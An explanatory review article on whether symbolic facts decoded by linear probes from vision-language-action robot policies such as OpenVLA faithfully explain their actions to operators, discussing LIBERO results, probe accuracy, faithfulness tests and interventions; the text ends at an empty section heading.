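# Can Decoded Symbolic States Explain a Robot Policy's Decisions to Its Operators?

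## How learned robot policies work and what an operator sees when one fails

A learned robot policy is a program that maps what a robot senses, together with an instruction, to the robot's next movements. Engineers train a neural network to do this instead of writing the rules by hand. They train it on demonstrations, which people usually record by steering the robot remotely, until the network's movements resemble the recorded ones. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), large networks that turn camera images and a text instruction into robot actions. Some can already do practical work for hours at a time. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) reports a VLA that made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight.

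Most learned robot policies output only movements. When one fails, the operator, who supervises the robot and must act, has to work out what went wrong from the robot's behaviour. Some researchers hope to help by reading facts such as "the gripper is holding the bowl" out of the policy's neural network while it runs and showing them to the operator.

### From image to movement

*OpenVLA* (2024) describes an open-source VLA with 7 billion parameters, trained on 970,000 robot demonstrations. Its design is fairly simple. At each control step, the network receives one camera image and an instruction, such as "pick up the black bowl and place it on the plate." Two image encoders divide the image into patches and turn each patch into a list of numbers. A small network called the projector converts these lists into the format in which a language model represents words. The patches and words then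 enter the language model, Llama 2, as a single sequence.

Llama 2 has 32 layers. Each layer takes the numbers that the layer below produced, combines information from across the sequence, and outputs a new set of numbers. These intermediate numbers are the network's activations, and in OpenVLA they come in lists of 4,096. Nobody assigned meanings to them, so whatever they represent about bowls and plates comes from training.

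OpenVLA outputs seven numbers at each step: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation, and one for opening or closing it. A language model can only output items from a fixed vocabulary, so the developers divided the usual range of each number into 256 equal bins and reassigned 256 rarely used vocabulary items to represent them. If the range along one axis were 2 cm, each bin would be about 0.08 mm wide. The robot makes the movement, the camera takes a new image, and the cycle repeats about six times a second on a single consumer graphics card. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) gives OpenVLA's history length as one image. The model has no memory between steps, so any information about the bowl in its activations comes from the current image and the instruction.

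Other VLAs divide the work between two networks. A large vision-language network, the backbone, processes the images and the instruction, and a smaller "action expert" generates the movements. In the model that *π0.5* (2025) describes, the backbone has 2 billion parameters and the action expert about 300 million. The expert uses a technique called flow matching, which refines random numbers over several passes into a sequence of 50 future actions. *π0.7* describes a later model with a 4-billion-parameter backbone and an 860-million-parameter expert. The expert receives the backbone's activations at every layer, but in π0.5 the backbone receives nothing from the expert. The backbone alone may therefore not explain the robot's movements, because the expert may ignore a fact that the backbone represents, and whatever the expert works out for itself never appears in the backbone.

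Where the actions come from, rather than their format, separates these types of policy. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) presents OpenVLA-OFT, a revision of OpenVLA that outputs continuous numbers instead of binned ones without adding a separate flow-matching expert. *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (2026) surveys a newer family of policies, some of which build on networks that generate video.

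A classical robot program is much easier to inspect. For the bowl task, an engineer might write a table of objects with their coordinates and a plan: move above the bowl, lower the gripper, close it, lift, move above the plate, open. If the robot stops, a technician can look up which step was running and compare the bowl's recorded coordinates with its actual position on the table. However, such programs are rigid. *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes symbolic architectures as reliable at reasoning but limited by predefined rules and hand-coded execution. A VLA doesn't need such rules, but it also has no line of code where an operator could look up its estimate of the bowl's position.

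### A bowl, a plate and a list of facts

The black bowl comes from LIBERO, a simulation benchmark of 130 manipulation tasks that Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built to study how robots carry knowledge from one task to the next. Researchers now use it widely to test VLAs. In all ten tasks of its LIBERO-Spatial suite, the robot must put a black bowl on a plate. The scene contains two identical black bowls, so the robot can identify the correct one only from the description of its location ("between the plate and the ramekin", "in the top drawer of the wooden cabinet").

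A model that scores highly on LIBERO may not do as well when the tasks are altered. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a model that completed 96.75% of 2,000 standard attempts. Without further training, the same model completed 80.03% of the tasks in *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a set of 10,030 altered versions. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) changed the objects, starting positions, instructions and surroundings, and found that models with standard scores above 90% fell to 0%. They concluded that these models had memorised action sequences and layouts. The 80% and 0% results are compatible because the models and alterations were different. A robot that puts the bowl on the plate in nearly every standard attempt may therefore not be tracking where the bowl is.

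LIBERO defines success in symbols. Each task has a goal such as On(A, B), and the simulation ends when the goal is true. The same notation can describe any moment of an attempt. A symbolic state is a list of true-or-false statements about objects and actions, and each statement is an atom. Lu and colleagues label four moments of a successful attempt at the bowl task, and three of their atoms change as follows (1 means true, 0 false):

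| Moment | on-table(bowl) | grasped(bowl) | on(bowl, plate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attempt begins | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The gripper closes on the bowl | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The arm lifts the bowl | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The bowl reaches the plate | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A fourth atom, should-move-towards(plate), is true while the arm carries the bowl and false once the bowl has arrived. The three atoms in the table describe the physical scene, while this one gives the next subgoal, which is closer to what an operator would want from an explanation. But Lu and colleagues obtained its value as they did the others, from detector functions they wrote for the simulated tasks. The label therefore records where the arm ought to go at that point in the task, not what the network was computing. Their full description has 224 atoms for objects and 12 for actions.

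To get from activations to atoms, researchers use a linear probe, a simple classifier that they train to read facts from one layer of the network:

y = sigmoid(Wh + b)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer at one moment, 4,096 numbers in OpenVLA's case. W is a table of weights with one row for each atom and one column for each activation, and b holds one constant per atom. For an atom such as grasped(bowl), the probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and adds the constant to get a score z. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), then converts z to a value between 0 and 1. A score of 0 becomes 0.5, 2 becomes 0.88 and −2 becomes 0.12. The values for all the atoms make up y, and those above 0.5 would ordinarily count as "true".

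Training the probe takes many pairs of activations and correct labels. An algorithm adjusts W and b to reduce the probe's errors, penalizing confident wrong answers most heavily, and does not change the policy. Researchers keep the probe this simple because a powerful classifier could compute the bowl's position from raw visual information, whereas a weighted sum succeeds only if the activations already represent the fact fairly directly. Lu and colleagues trained such probes on OpenVLA and displayed the decoded atoms beside the live camera feed.

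### What would make the list an explanation

A fact is decodable if a probe can recover it from the activations, whether or not the policy uses it. For instance, a probe might recover a cabinet's position from every layer of OpenVLA even if that position never affects the robot's movements.

An explanation has to do more than this, and it can be judged by two separate standards. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a paper about language software, distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees, since any explanation short enough to read leaves something out.

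Suppose a policy has memorised a path, as Zhou and colleagues concluded of the models they tested, and would send the arm to the same spot even if the bowl were somewhere else. In one attempt the bowl is at that spot, and the arm picks it up while the operator's screen shows on-table(bowl) and should-move-towards(bowl). Both atoms are correct, and they convincingly suggest that the robot went there because the bowl was there, but that explanation is unfaithful. The operator could discover this by moving the bowl and running the policy again, but not by watching that one attempt.

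*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of test to driving. A policy changes lanes and generates text giving a fallen tree as the reason. If the tree caused the lane change, the policy should drive straight on when the researchers edit the tree out of the image.

An explanation can help people without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. The highlights are unrelated to how the model reached its answer, but users would still do better with them because sensible-looking highlights appear only with correct answers. A faithful explanation might also be unhelpful, since an operator might learn nothing from an accurate account of 4,096 activations. Evidence that a display helps operators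 is therefore not evidence that it reports the causes of the robot's actions, or vice versa.

### Slips, lapses and mistakes

Robots fail in ways that look different to an observer. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply three categories from research on human error to a robot arm tasked with putting a plastic water bottle in the trash.

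In a slip, the robot attempts the right task but gets the movement wrong. For example, the gripper stays closed and pushes the bottle along. In a lapse, the robot stops making progress. For example, the arm moves into position, freezes for 15 seconds and eventually returns to rest. In a mistake, the robot smoothly carries out a different task, such as dropping a reusable thermos in the trash and leaving the bottle where it was.

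With the black bowl, a slip might be a gripper that closes beside the rim and fails to pick up the bowl, and a lapse might be an arm that hovers over the table. A policy without memory could easily get stuck like this, since the image barely changes once the arm stops moving, and nearly identical images tend to produce nearly identical outputs. A mistake could be very hard to spot. If the robot takes the wrong one of the two identical bowls, the operator sees a black bowl arrive on the plate, just as in a success.

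People misread these failures even when they know the task. Violette and colleagues showed videos to 326 participants, and 42% of those who saw the thermos go into the trash judged that the robot had succeeded. The researchers also asked whether the robot had "difficulty physically moving the water bottle", a question meant to identify slips. Of all participants, 29% gave an answer that did not fit their video, mostly because they said yes to lapses and mistakes. A person was secretly steering the arm in these short online videos, so the study measures how viewers interpret failures and cannot show what goes wrong inside a policy.

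Even a viewer who names the failure correctly may not know its cause. When the gripper closes beside the bowl, the network may have represented the bowl in the wrong place. It may also have represented the bowl in the right place but produced a poor movement, or replayed a path from training that depended little on the bowl's position. A misaligned camera would cause a failure that looks much the same. Some failures also begin well before they become obvious. *ProTracer* (2026), which diagnoses failures from joint and gripper readings as well as images, gives the example of a robot that moves on to placing an object it never grasped. Other failures have more than one cause. *Which Hand Was Late?* (2026) uses a two-handed task designed so that the cause of each failure can be determined from the robot's recorded trace instead of judged from video. When a failure had two causes, the robot recovered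 only after both were corrected.

The cause of a failure matters to an operator because it affects what to do next. Operators can stop the robot, move the bowl, reword the instruction or take over by remote control. Amin and colleagues had experts take over this way during autonomous runs and used the corrections as training data. Ai and colleagues describe a model that also accepts step-by-step instructions from a person while it works. A new instruction might well correct a mistake, but it won't fix a misaligned camera. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) notes that very different errors can trigger the same "failure" signal but require entirely different responses.

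Developers need different information from operators. They can replay a failed attempt, alter activations, collect new data and retrain the network, so a detailed view of its internals is valuable to them even if it takes days to interpret. An operator may have only seconds and usually cannot change the network. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026), which covers generative AI more broadly, notes that technical people largely design transparency tools for other technical people. A panel of decoded atoms could easily become another such tool. It is more readable than raw activations, but 236 true-or-false statements are a lot to scan while a bowl slides off a table. Studies of operators will have to show which of these statements, if any, they can use.

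Whether decoded symbolic states can explain a robot policy's decisions to its operators depends on whether the decoded facts drive the robot's actions, stay accurate when the robot fails, and help a person correct a failed manipulation.

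## The case for explaining decisions by decoding symbolic states

Lu and colleagues put decoded atoms on a screen beside the robot's camera feed. Such a screen explains the robot's decisions to an operator only if four premises hold:

1. The policy's activations carry symbolic facts, such as grasped(bowl), that a probe can read.
2. The decoded facts are the policy's own representation of the scene.
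3. That representation guided the robot's action.
4. An operator can understand the decoded facts.

If the representation did not guide the action, the screen may describe the scene correctly, but it is not a faithful explanation.

Lu and colleagues make the fairly cautious claim that their system lets users check whether OpenVLA's internal representation matches the environment. Such a check could be useful even if that representation never affected the robot's movements. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models*, go further and credit the system with "decision transparency". They argue that people find it harder to debug or trust a robot that cannot explain its decisions.

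### Why decoding is attractive

A probe decodes symbolic states from a copy of the policy's activations, so the robot moves exactly as it would without the probe. Engineers can therefore add probes to a working policy without risk of making it worse.

Probes also take little compute to run, since OpenVLA already computes its activations to act. Two probes that covered all 236 atoms would have 966,656 weights between them (236 × 4,096), or about 0.014% of the model's 7 billion parameters. But retraining the policy changes its activations, so the old probe weights may give wrong readings and someone has to fit new ones.

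Symbols also let a program check the decoded state for contradictions. A bowl cannot be both on the plate and inside the drawer, so a list that contains both atoms must contain an error. Nobody could write such a rule for 4,096 unlabelled numbers. The check does not require knowing where the bowl really is, so it would also work on a physical robot, where no simulator supplies the correct answer.

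The best argument that operators need symbols comes from Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021), in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*. They argue that AI systems should communicate with people in symbols because people reason in symbols, whether or not the systems do. Otherwise, people would have to learn the network's internal representations or exchange raw data with it, such as images and motion trajectories, and exchanging raw data takes far too much mental effort in complex tasks. They also see little reason to expect that the abstractions a network develops will match human ones, so the vocabulary should come from people. Lu and colleagues' atoms meet that condition, since the researchers chose them.

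This argument is a reason to show operators symbols, but not a reason to get them from any particular source. A separate object detector running on the camera feed could also produce on(bowl, plate). Decoding symbols from the policy's activations has an advantage over the detector only if the decoded facts reveal something about the policy.

Kambhampati and colleagues also expect any link between symbols and raw data to be noisy, and any starting vocabulary to be incomplete. Some of them had earlier built a system that lets users ask why the robot chose one plan over another. It looks for a reason in the user's vocabulary, such as an unmet precondition for the other plan. If it finds none, it can report that the vocabulary lacks the necessary concept. Lu and colleagues' panel lists the current atoms but doesn't answer such questions, so the operator has to connect the atoms to the robot's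 movement.

### Sixty-six probes on OpenVLA

Lu and colleagues took activations from the 32 layers of OpenVLA's language model and from the input to the first layer, which they counted as "layer 0". On each of these 33 sets of activations, they trained one probe for the 224 object atoms and another for the 12 action atoms, making 66 probes.

The object atoms cover spatial relations (on the table, on, inside, behind, in front of, left of and right of) and two properties, open and turned on. The action atoms represent what the gripper has grasped and what it should move towards.

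The training data came from a version of OpenVLA already fine-tuned on the LIBERO-Spatial tasks. Lu and colleagues ran it until they had five successful rollouts, or complete attempts, for each of the ten tasks. At every time step, they stored the activations and the atoms that their detector functions identified as true in the simulator.

They then put each whole rollout in either the training set or the test set. This matters because consecutive frames of a robot video are almost identical. If frame 50 were in the training set and frame 51 in the test set, a probe could do well on frame 51 just by having fitted frame 50.

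They also removed any atom that was true in fewer than 1% or more than 99% of the training frames, since a probe can predict a label that never changes without reading anything. They did not otherwise balance true and false labels. This removed the atoms for "turned on", because the stove stayed off throughout, and those for "on the table", because most objects never left it. But in tasks where the bowl starts on the table, a successful robot has to lift it off, so removing the "on the table" atoms left out a fact that an operator might well want.

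Accuracy on the test rollouts was above 0.90 in most layers for both object and action atoms. It was much lower in layer 0 for every category. Lu and colleagues suggest that layer holds only low-level features.

Lu and colleagues had also predicted that object atoms would be easiest to read in early layers and action atoms in later ones, as if the network processed the scene first and then selected an action. This order would have been some evidence that the probes were tracking stages in the policy's processing, but the results did not show it. The researchers think their data may have made the task too easy, so that high scores at every layer hid any difference between layers.

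### The DIARC interface

Lu and colleagues connected the probes to DIARC, a cognitive architecture that stores facts as symbols and reasons over them with explicit rules. The user picks one of the bowl-and-plate commands in DIARC, which passes it to OpenVLA. A server runs the simulated robot, sends OpenVLA the latest camera frame and carries out the movement OpenVLA returns. Meanwhile, one probe reads the layer that gave the best results for object atoms, and another reads the best layer for action atoms. DIARC adds their output to its beliefs.

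The user sees the camera feed on the left, refreshed five to ten times a second, and the decoded atoms on the right. An atom turns green when it becomes true and red when it becomes false, so the user doesn't have to reread the whole list at every frame. If the decoding is correct, grasped(bowl) and should-move-towards(plate) turn green when the gripper closes on the bowl, and should-move-towards(bowl) turns red. After the task ends, a timeline slider lets the user go back to any moment and see the image and atoms together.

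Colouring the changes also draws attention to the probes' errors. If the panel shows 100 atoms and the probes are right 95% of the time, about five atoms would be wrong in an average frame. Whenever a probe misreads an atom for a single frame, the entry flashes one colour and then the other, although nothing has happened on the table. Showing a new value only after it has lasted several frames would remove many of these flashes, but it would also slightly delay the display of real changes.

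DIARC can also check for contradictions, such as a bowl that is both on the plate and inside a drawer. Lu and colleagues do not report how often contradictions occurred in their runs. DIARC sends the instruction and receives the atoms, but it never changes the robot's movements. Lu and colleagues leave intervening on contradictions and answering a user's questions during a task to future work.

A contradiction alert would be hard for an operator to interpret. OpenVLA's representation of the bowl's position may be confused, or one probe output may be wrong. Each atom has its own row of weights, and nothing in the probe prevents contradictory outputs. The alert would also miss errors that don't create a contradiction, such as the panel showing on(bowl, plate) when the bowl has landed beside the plate.

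### What 90% accuracy shows

The meaning of a score above 0.90 depends on how often each atom is true. If an atom is true in 8% of frames, a "probe" that ignores the activations and always outputs "false" is 92% accurate. Lu and colleagues' filter would keep this atom because 8% is within its range of 1% to 99%.

Balanced accuracy shows the problem because it averages the probe's accuracy on frames where the fact is true with its accuracy on frames where the fact is false. The table compares the constant output with an imperfect probe that does read the fact.

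| Probe | Correct on the 80 true frames | Correct on the 920 false frames | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always outputs "false" | 0 | 920 | 92% | 50% |
| Reads the fact imperfectly | 60 | 860 | 92% | 84% |

Both score 92% on ordinary accuracy, although only one would give an operator any information. Lu and colleagues report ordinary accuracy but not how often each atom was true. The atoms that matter most to an operator may well be true only rarely. For instance, LIBERO ends a rollout once the bowl is on the plate, so on(bowl, plate) is probably false in nearly every frame.

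Lu and colleagues averaged accuracy over all the atoms of each relation, which can also hide an atom that is decoded poorly. If "on" had 20 atoms, and 19 reached 99% while the one about the bowl and the plate reached only 50%, the average would still be about 97%.

The later layers' activations probably carry information about the rollout beyond how common each atom is, because their probes scored clearly higher than layer 0's. Probes at every layer had the same labels, and any of them could have produced a constant output by setting its weights to zero and relying on the constant term b. If the later activations had added nothing, their probes should therefore have scored close to layer 0's. It's hard to say how much information they add without the missing base rates.

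It is also unclear what this information is about. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the states were much easier to decode because every object except the two black bowls sits in the same place in all ten tasks, and the robot always moves a bowl to the plate. A probe might score highly by detecting only which task is running and how far the robot has got. The instruction alone could reveal the task, since the words "in the top drawer of the wooden cabinet" state where the bowl starts. Splitting the data by rollout does not prevent this, because the same ten tasks can appear in both the training and test sets.

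A better test would vary the instruction and the scene separately. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) does half of this by keeping the scene and the robot's starting position fixed while changing which object the instruction names. It pairs each of ten scenes with six targets, for 60 combinations, so a probe cannot find the target by recognising the scene. Researchers can also use control tasks, which check whether a probe could learn arbitrary labels just as well.

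All 50 of Lu and colleagues' rollouts succeeded, so their accuracy figures do not cover failures, when an operator would most need the panel. They did not alter activations to see whether the robot's behaviour changed, and they did not test the interface with operators. With the reservations above, their results support the premise that activations carry symbolic facts, but they leave the other three premises untested.

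### Do the decoded facts belong to the policy?

The probes were trained on simulator labels to predict the true state of the scene, but explaining a decision requires the state as the policy represents it. The two will usually match in a successful rollout, so high accuracy cannot show which one a probe has learned to decode.

When a policy is wrong about the scene, a probe that reports the true state doesn't report what the policy represents. Suppose OpenVLA mistakes a shadow for the bowl and sends the gripper there. A probe that reported the policy's representation would place the bowl at the shadow. The operator would see the mistake, but the probe would score lower on accuracy. If the probe instead reported the bowl's true position, it would score perfectly and the operator would not see why the policy failed. Beyond a certain point, then, higher accuracy on failed rollouts could be a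 sign that the probe is not reporting the policy's representation.

Probes can recover such facts even from networks that control no robot. *ALPS* (2026) reads ten "on" and "in" relations per LIBERO task suite, along with object positions, from general-purpose image encoders, which turn pictures into numbers. With one of these encoders, the average error for an object's current position was about 1.0 cm in LIBERO-Object and 1.8 cm in LIBERO-Spatial. OpenVLA also starts with image encoders, so information about the bowl's position may pass from them into the language model's layers and remain readable there even if later computation doesn't use it. *ALPS* also scores the relations by F1, which counts both missed and false detections, so a probe that always answers "false" gets no credit for detecting true relations.

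*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for counting a decoded state as something like a system's own belief. The paper is about language models and sentences, but the conditions carry over to robots fairly well. The state should be accurate where the system can be expected to get things right. It should be coherent, meaning free of contradictions and stable under rewording. It should be uniform, so that the same decoding method works across different subjects. The system should also use the state in producing its output.

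They argue that accuracy alone is not enough because many other properties coincide with truth in any practical dataset. In earlier work, they re-examined other researchers' probes for whether a language model represents a sentence as true. The original sentences contained no negations. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. LIBERO-Spatial's fixed layouts could hide a similar weakness, since a probe that had only learned to recognise the task would still score highly as long as objects such as the cabinet stayed in place.

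Lu and colleagues' atoms would allow a direct test of coherence. Whenever left-of(bowl, plate) is true, right-of(plate, bowl) should be true too. Herrmann and Levinstein use nearly the same example, with a dog and a cup. Researchers could count how often such pairs disagree in recordings of real robots, without labelling any frames. Frequent disagreement would be a good reason to distrust the panel, but agreement would prove less, because the true scene is coherent and a probe that only recovered the scene from the image would also pass. Herrmann and Levinstein also find that coherence is not enough to identify beliefs, because too many other things satisfy it.

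Their condition of use corresponds to the premise that the representation guided the action. No measure of a probe's accuracy can establish it.

### What later probes can and cannot read

Later studies suggest that Lu and colleagues' basic result extends beyond OpenVLA. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that linear probes recovered task-relevant information from every VLA architecture it tested. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues study how well linear methods can separate features that matter for action. *Progress Probes P^2* (2026) applies linear probes to π0.5 as a lightweight runtime monitor, which raises an alarm when failure looks likely.

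Some facts are much harder to decode than others. Xu (2026), in *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, probed seven VLAs, including OpenVLA, for twelve properties of everyday objects. Xu avoided two of the weaknesses in Lu and colleagues' experiment by using balanced accuracy and testing the probes on objects absent from the probes' training data. In the activations for the words that name the object, probes identified its category with an accuracy 0.41 above chance. For mass and fragility, the margin was only 0.19. Chance is 0.5 for picking the heavier of two objects, so the probe was right about 69% of the time.

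Xu also made objects in LIBERO heavier. In one task, the mug's mass rose from 16.5 to 186.1 grams and the image showed it full of coffee. π0.5 had completed the original task but dropped the heavier mug. An operator would want to know whether the policy had detected the extra weight. None of Lu and colleagues' 236 atoms covers weight, and Xu's results suggest that an added weight atom would give unreliable readings. Kambhampati and colleagues' worry about incomplete vocabularies applies here, but adding atoms won't help if the activations contain little information about the missing fact.

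Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, tried to read what would happen next. They thought it trivial to find the current scene in OpenVLA's activations, because the model receives an image of it. Their probes instead predicted how the scene would change over the next 1, 3, 10 or 30 steps. To describe a scene, they averaged OpenVLA's embeddings, the numbers that represent the image before the language model processes it. The quantity to predict was the later average minus the current one:

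Δe = e(t + K) − e(t)

Here t is the current step and K is the number of steps ahead. The study used 400 rollouts, 100 from each of four LIBERO suites, and activations from layers 7, 15, 22 and 30.

They scored the probes by R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average. On LIBERO-Spatial, the best probes reached 0.14 for one step ahead, 0.25 for three, 0.47 for ten and 0.62 for thirty. Changes over a single step are small compared with the noise, which explains why predictions further ahead did better. Middle layers generally worked better than late ones. Linear probes did at least as well as small neural networks, which supports Lu and colleagues' choice of a simple probe.

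Molinari and colleagues also included a baseline that Lu and colleagues lacked. They trained a second set of probes on the current embeddings alone, to see how much a probe could predict without the language model's computation. Probes with access to the activations did better in every suite and at every distance, so the language model's layers contain information about the coming change that a probe could not get from the averaged image.

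Molinari and colleagues take this as evidence that OpenVLA has an internal "world model", a representation of how its surroundings respond to actions. The evidence may have a simpler explanation. When a policy is about to move the arm left, its activations probably contain that movement, and anyone who knows the arm will move left can predict much of how the picture will change. This might be even better for an operator, since the coming movement is closer to the robot's decision than a list of object positions is. But the comparison with embeddings shows only that the network computed the information. Molinari and colleagues did not alter the activations to test whether the robot's actions depended on that information, and they note that averaging over the image ruled out such interventions.

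The effect was also smaller in versions of OpenVLA fine-tuned on LIBERO, like the one Lu and colleagues used. Narrow training may have left these models with less general knowledge of how scenes change, which would fit the findings that such models memorise movements.

Molinari and colleagues propose using their probes to let a person approve or veto an action before the robot carries it out. A probe would predict the action's effect, and a second network, a sparse autoencoder, would break that prediction into readable features, such as "mug" fading from the table and appearing at the arm. They did not train the autoencoder, so this is still only a design. But it would give the operator information in time to stop the robot, whereas Lu and colleagues' panel shows the current state and their slider works only after the task has ended.

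### Using decoded positions to correct the robot

*ProbeAct* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reads object positions from layer 8 of OpenVLA-OFT and uses them to help the robot recover from failed grasps, without involving an operator. Its probe, a neural network with four hidden layers, is considerably more powerful than Lu and colleagues' weighted sums. Zhang and colleagues trained it on 50,000 pairs of activations and true object positions from the simulator.

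A set of rules compares the decoded positions with the gripper's movements. If the gripper closes completely, it has nothing between its fingers. If the gripper rises while the decoded position of the bowl stays where it was, the grasp has also failed. After a first failure the system pushes the arm back and lets the policy try again. If the robot fails again in the same region, the system marks a spherical zone around the failure point c, with radius r, and limits how fast the gripper can approach it. For a gripper at position x it computes

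h(x) = ‖x − c‖² − r²

which is positive outside the zone and negative inside. It then checks the movement u that the policy proposes against the condition

∇h(x) · u ≥ −γh(x)

where ∇h(x) equals 2(x − c), pointing directly away from c, and γ sets how strict the limit is. Suppose the gripper is 5 cm from the failure point, the radius is 3 cm, γ is 1 and the policy proposes to move 4 cm straight towards the point. Then h is 25 − 9 = 16. The left side of the condition is 10 × (−4) = −40, which is below the limit of −16. The system makes the smallest correction that satisfies the condition, and the gripper advances 1.6 cm instead of 4. Movements that already satisfy it pass through unchanged.

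In simulated tests on LIBERO-Plus, the benchmark of altered tasks, ProbeAct raised OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 69.6% to 74.1%. The gain was largest when the robot started from an unusual position, where the rate rose from 31.9% to 40.3%. In one part of the benchmark, the policy completed 151 tasks with ProbeAct that it had failed on its own, but it failed another 724 with or without ProbeAct.

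The improvement shows that decoded positions can be part of a useful system, but not how much they contribute. The rule about a fully closed gripper needs no probe, and the formula that alters the movement uses the place where the grasp failed, not the decoded position of the bowl. Zhang and colleagues do not compare their system with one that gets positions from a separate object detector.

Another of their measurements is more relevant to explanation. In 300 rollouts with rearranged objects, they measured how far the probe's estimate of the target object's position was from its true position, and how far the gripper was from that true position when it first closed. In successful rollouts, the probe was off by 3.4 cm and the gripper by 7.8 cm. In failed ones, the gripper was off by 34.9 cm, but the probe was off by only 10.4 cm according to the paper's table, or 12.4 cm according to its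 text. Zhang and colleagues conclude that OpenVLA-OFT still represented roughly where the object was when it reached for the wrong place, and they attribute the failures to memorised movements.

This suggests that decoded readings can stay roughly accurate during failures, although an error of 10 cm is too large to tell an operator whether a bowl is on a plate or next to it. It also counts against the claim that decoded facts explain what the robot did. If the activations placed the bowl roughly correctly and the gripper closed 35 cm away, the bowl's represented position did not determine where the gripper went. A panel showing that position would mislead operators about why the gripper moved there, even though it would be nearly right about the scene.

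With four hidden layers, the probe may be powerful enough to work out the bowl's position from the grid of image features still present in layer 8, even if the policy never does. In that case, the policy may have failed to locate the bowl, and the fault would lie in how it processes the image rather than in how it turns a known position into movement. Developers would repair these two faults differently, but an operator might not need to distinguish them. A display of the bowl's decoded position and where the gripper is heading could be more useful to the operator, since a 35 cm gap between the two would be a reason to stop the robot.

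## The case that an encoding explains only what it causes

When OpenVLA-OFT failed in Zhang and colleagues' tests, their probe still decoded roughly the right position for the object, but the gripper closed somewhere else. Mechanistic interpretability researchers, who try to work out how a network's internal parts produce its output, hold that an internal encoding explains an action only if changing the encoding changes the action in the predicted way. They would not accept the decoded position alone as an explanation of the gripper's movement.

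Suppose the operator's screen shows the bowl to the left of the plate, and the arm moves left. To test whether the encoded position guided the arm, a researcher can edit the activations until the probe places the bowl on the right, without changing the bowl's real position or the camera image. If the arm moves right, the policy was using the encoding. If it still moves left, something else was probably guiding it. If it shakes or freezes, the test shows very little, because a large enough edit almost anywhere in a network disrupts its behaviour. Researchers therefore try random edits of the same size and check that these do not have the same effect.

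### How language researchers came to doubt probes

In the late 2010s, language researchers trained probes to read grammatical facts, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from the activations of language networks. Many took high accuracy as a sign that the network had learned grammar. Hewitt and Liang pointed out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes* (2019) that the probe might have learned it instead. Even if the activations only identify the word, a probe can memorise that "dog" is a noun.

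Their remedy was the control task. They gave each word a random label, kept that label wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The labels mean nothing, so a probe can only memorise them. They then calculated

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

Suppose one probe scores 97% on the real labels and 92% on the random ones, while another scores 95% and 70%. The first is more accurate, but its selectivity is only 5 points, compared with 25 for the second, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about the network. Hewitt and Liang similarly found that probes on the first layer of ELMo, an early language network, were slightly more accurate than probes on the second layer but much less selective. They also found that, for labelling parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy,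 which supports using simple probes on robots.

A control task for LIBERO-Spatial could give each of the ten tasks a random true-or-false label. A probe that recognises the task could learn all ten labels. If the probe predicted these labels as accurately as it predicted the atom for "the bowl is in the drawer", its accuracy on the atom would be poor evidence that the policy tracks the bowl.

Control tasks have also been criticised. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they reward pure memorisation and bear little resemblance to language, in which a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 94.28% on parts of speech and 74.48% on random labels. The gap of 19.80 points made it appear the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

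Even a perfectly selective probe cannot show whether the network uses a property, which was a central criticism in Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2022).

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) directly tested whether a model uses the properties that a probe can read from its activations. They removed a property, such as part of speech, from the activations of BERT, a network that fills in missing words, and measured how much worse its predictions became. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions. How easily a probe could read a property did not predict how much BERT relied on it.

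Jacovi and Goldberg, who also worked on *Amnesic Probing*, had already examined the assumptions behind tests of faithfulness. Some tests assume that two models with the same outputs reason in the same way. Robot policies give good reason to doubt this, since a policy that tracks the bowl and one that has memorised a path can both succeed in every standard attempt. Other tests assume that a model reasons similarly about similar inputs, or that each part of an input contributes independently. The independence assumption also matters when researchers remove facts from activations. If a policy encodes the bowl's position twice, removing one copy may not change its behaviour, even though it depends on the position. Jacovi and Goldberg also advise against asking people to rate faithfulness, because people cannot see the model's reasoning and end up rating plausibility.

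Decodability can still be a good guide to which parts of a policy matter. In *Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations*, Mitra, Luo and colleagues (2025) retrained 20 of a VLA's attention heads, the components that combine information from across the input. When they chose the heads whose activations best predicted the demonstrated actions, a real arm put a marker in a mug in 80% of attempts. When they chose heads by a method labelled CMA, which usually stands for causal mediation analysis, it succeeded in 15%. These results compare ways of choosing which heads to retrain, so they don't show which heads caused any particular movement.

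### Editing activations while the robot runs

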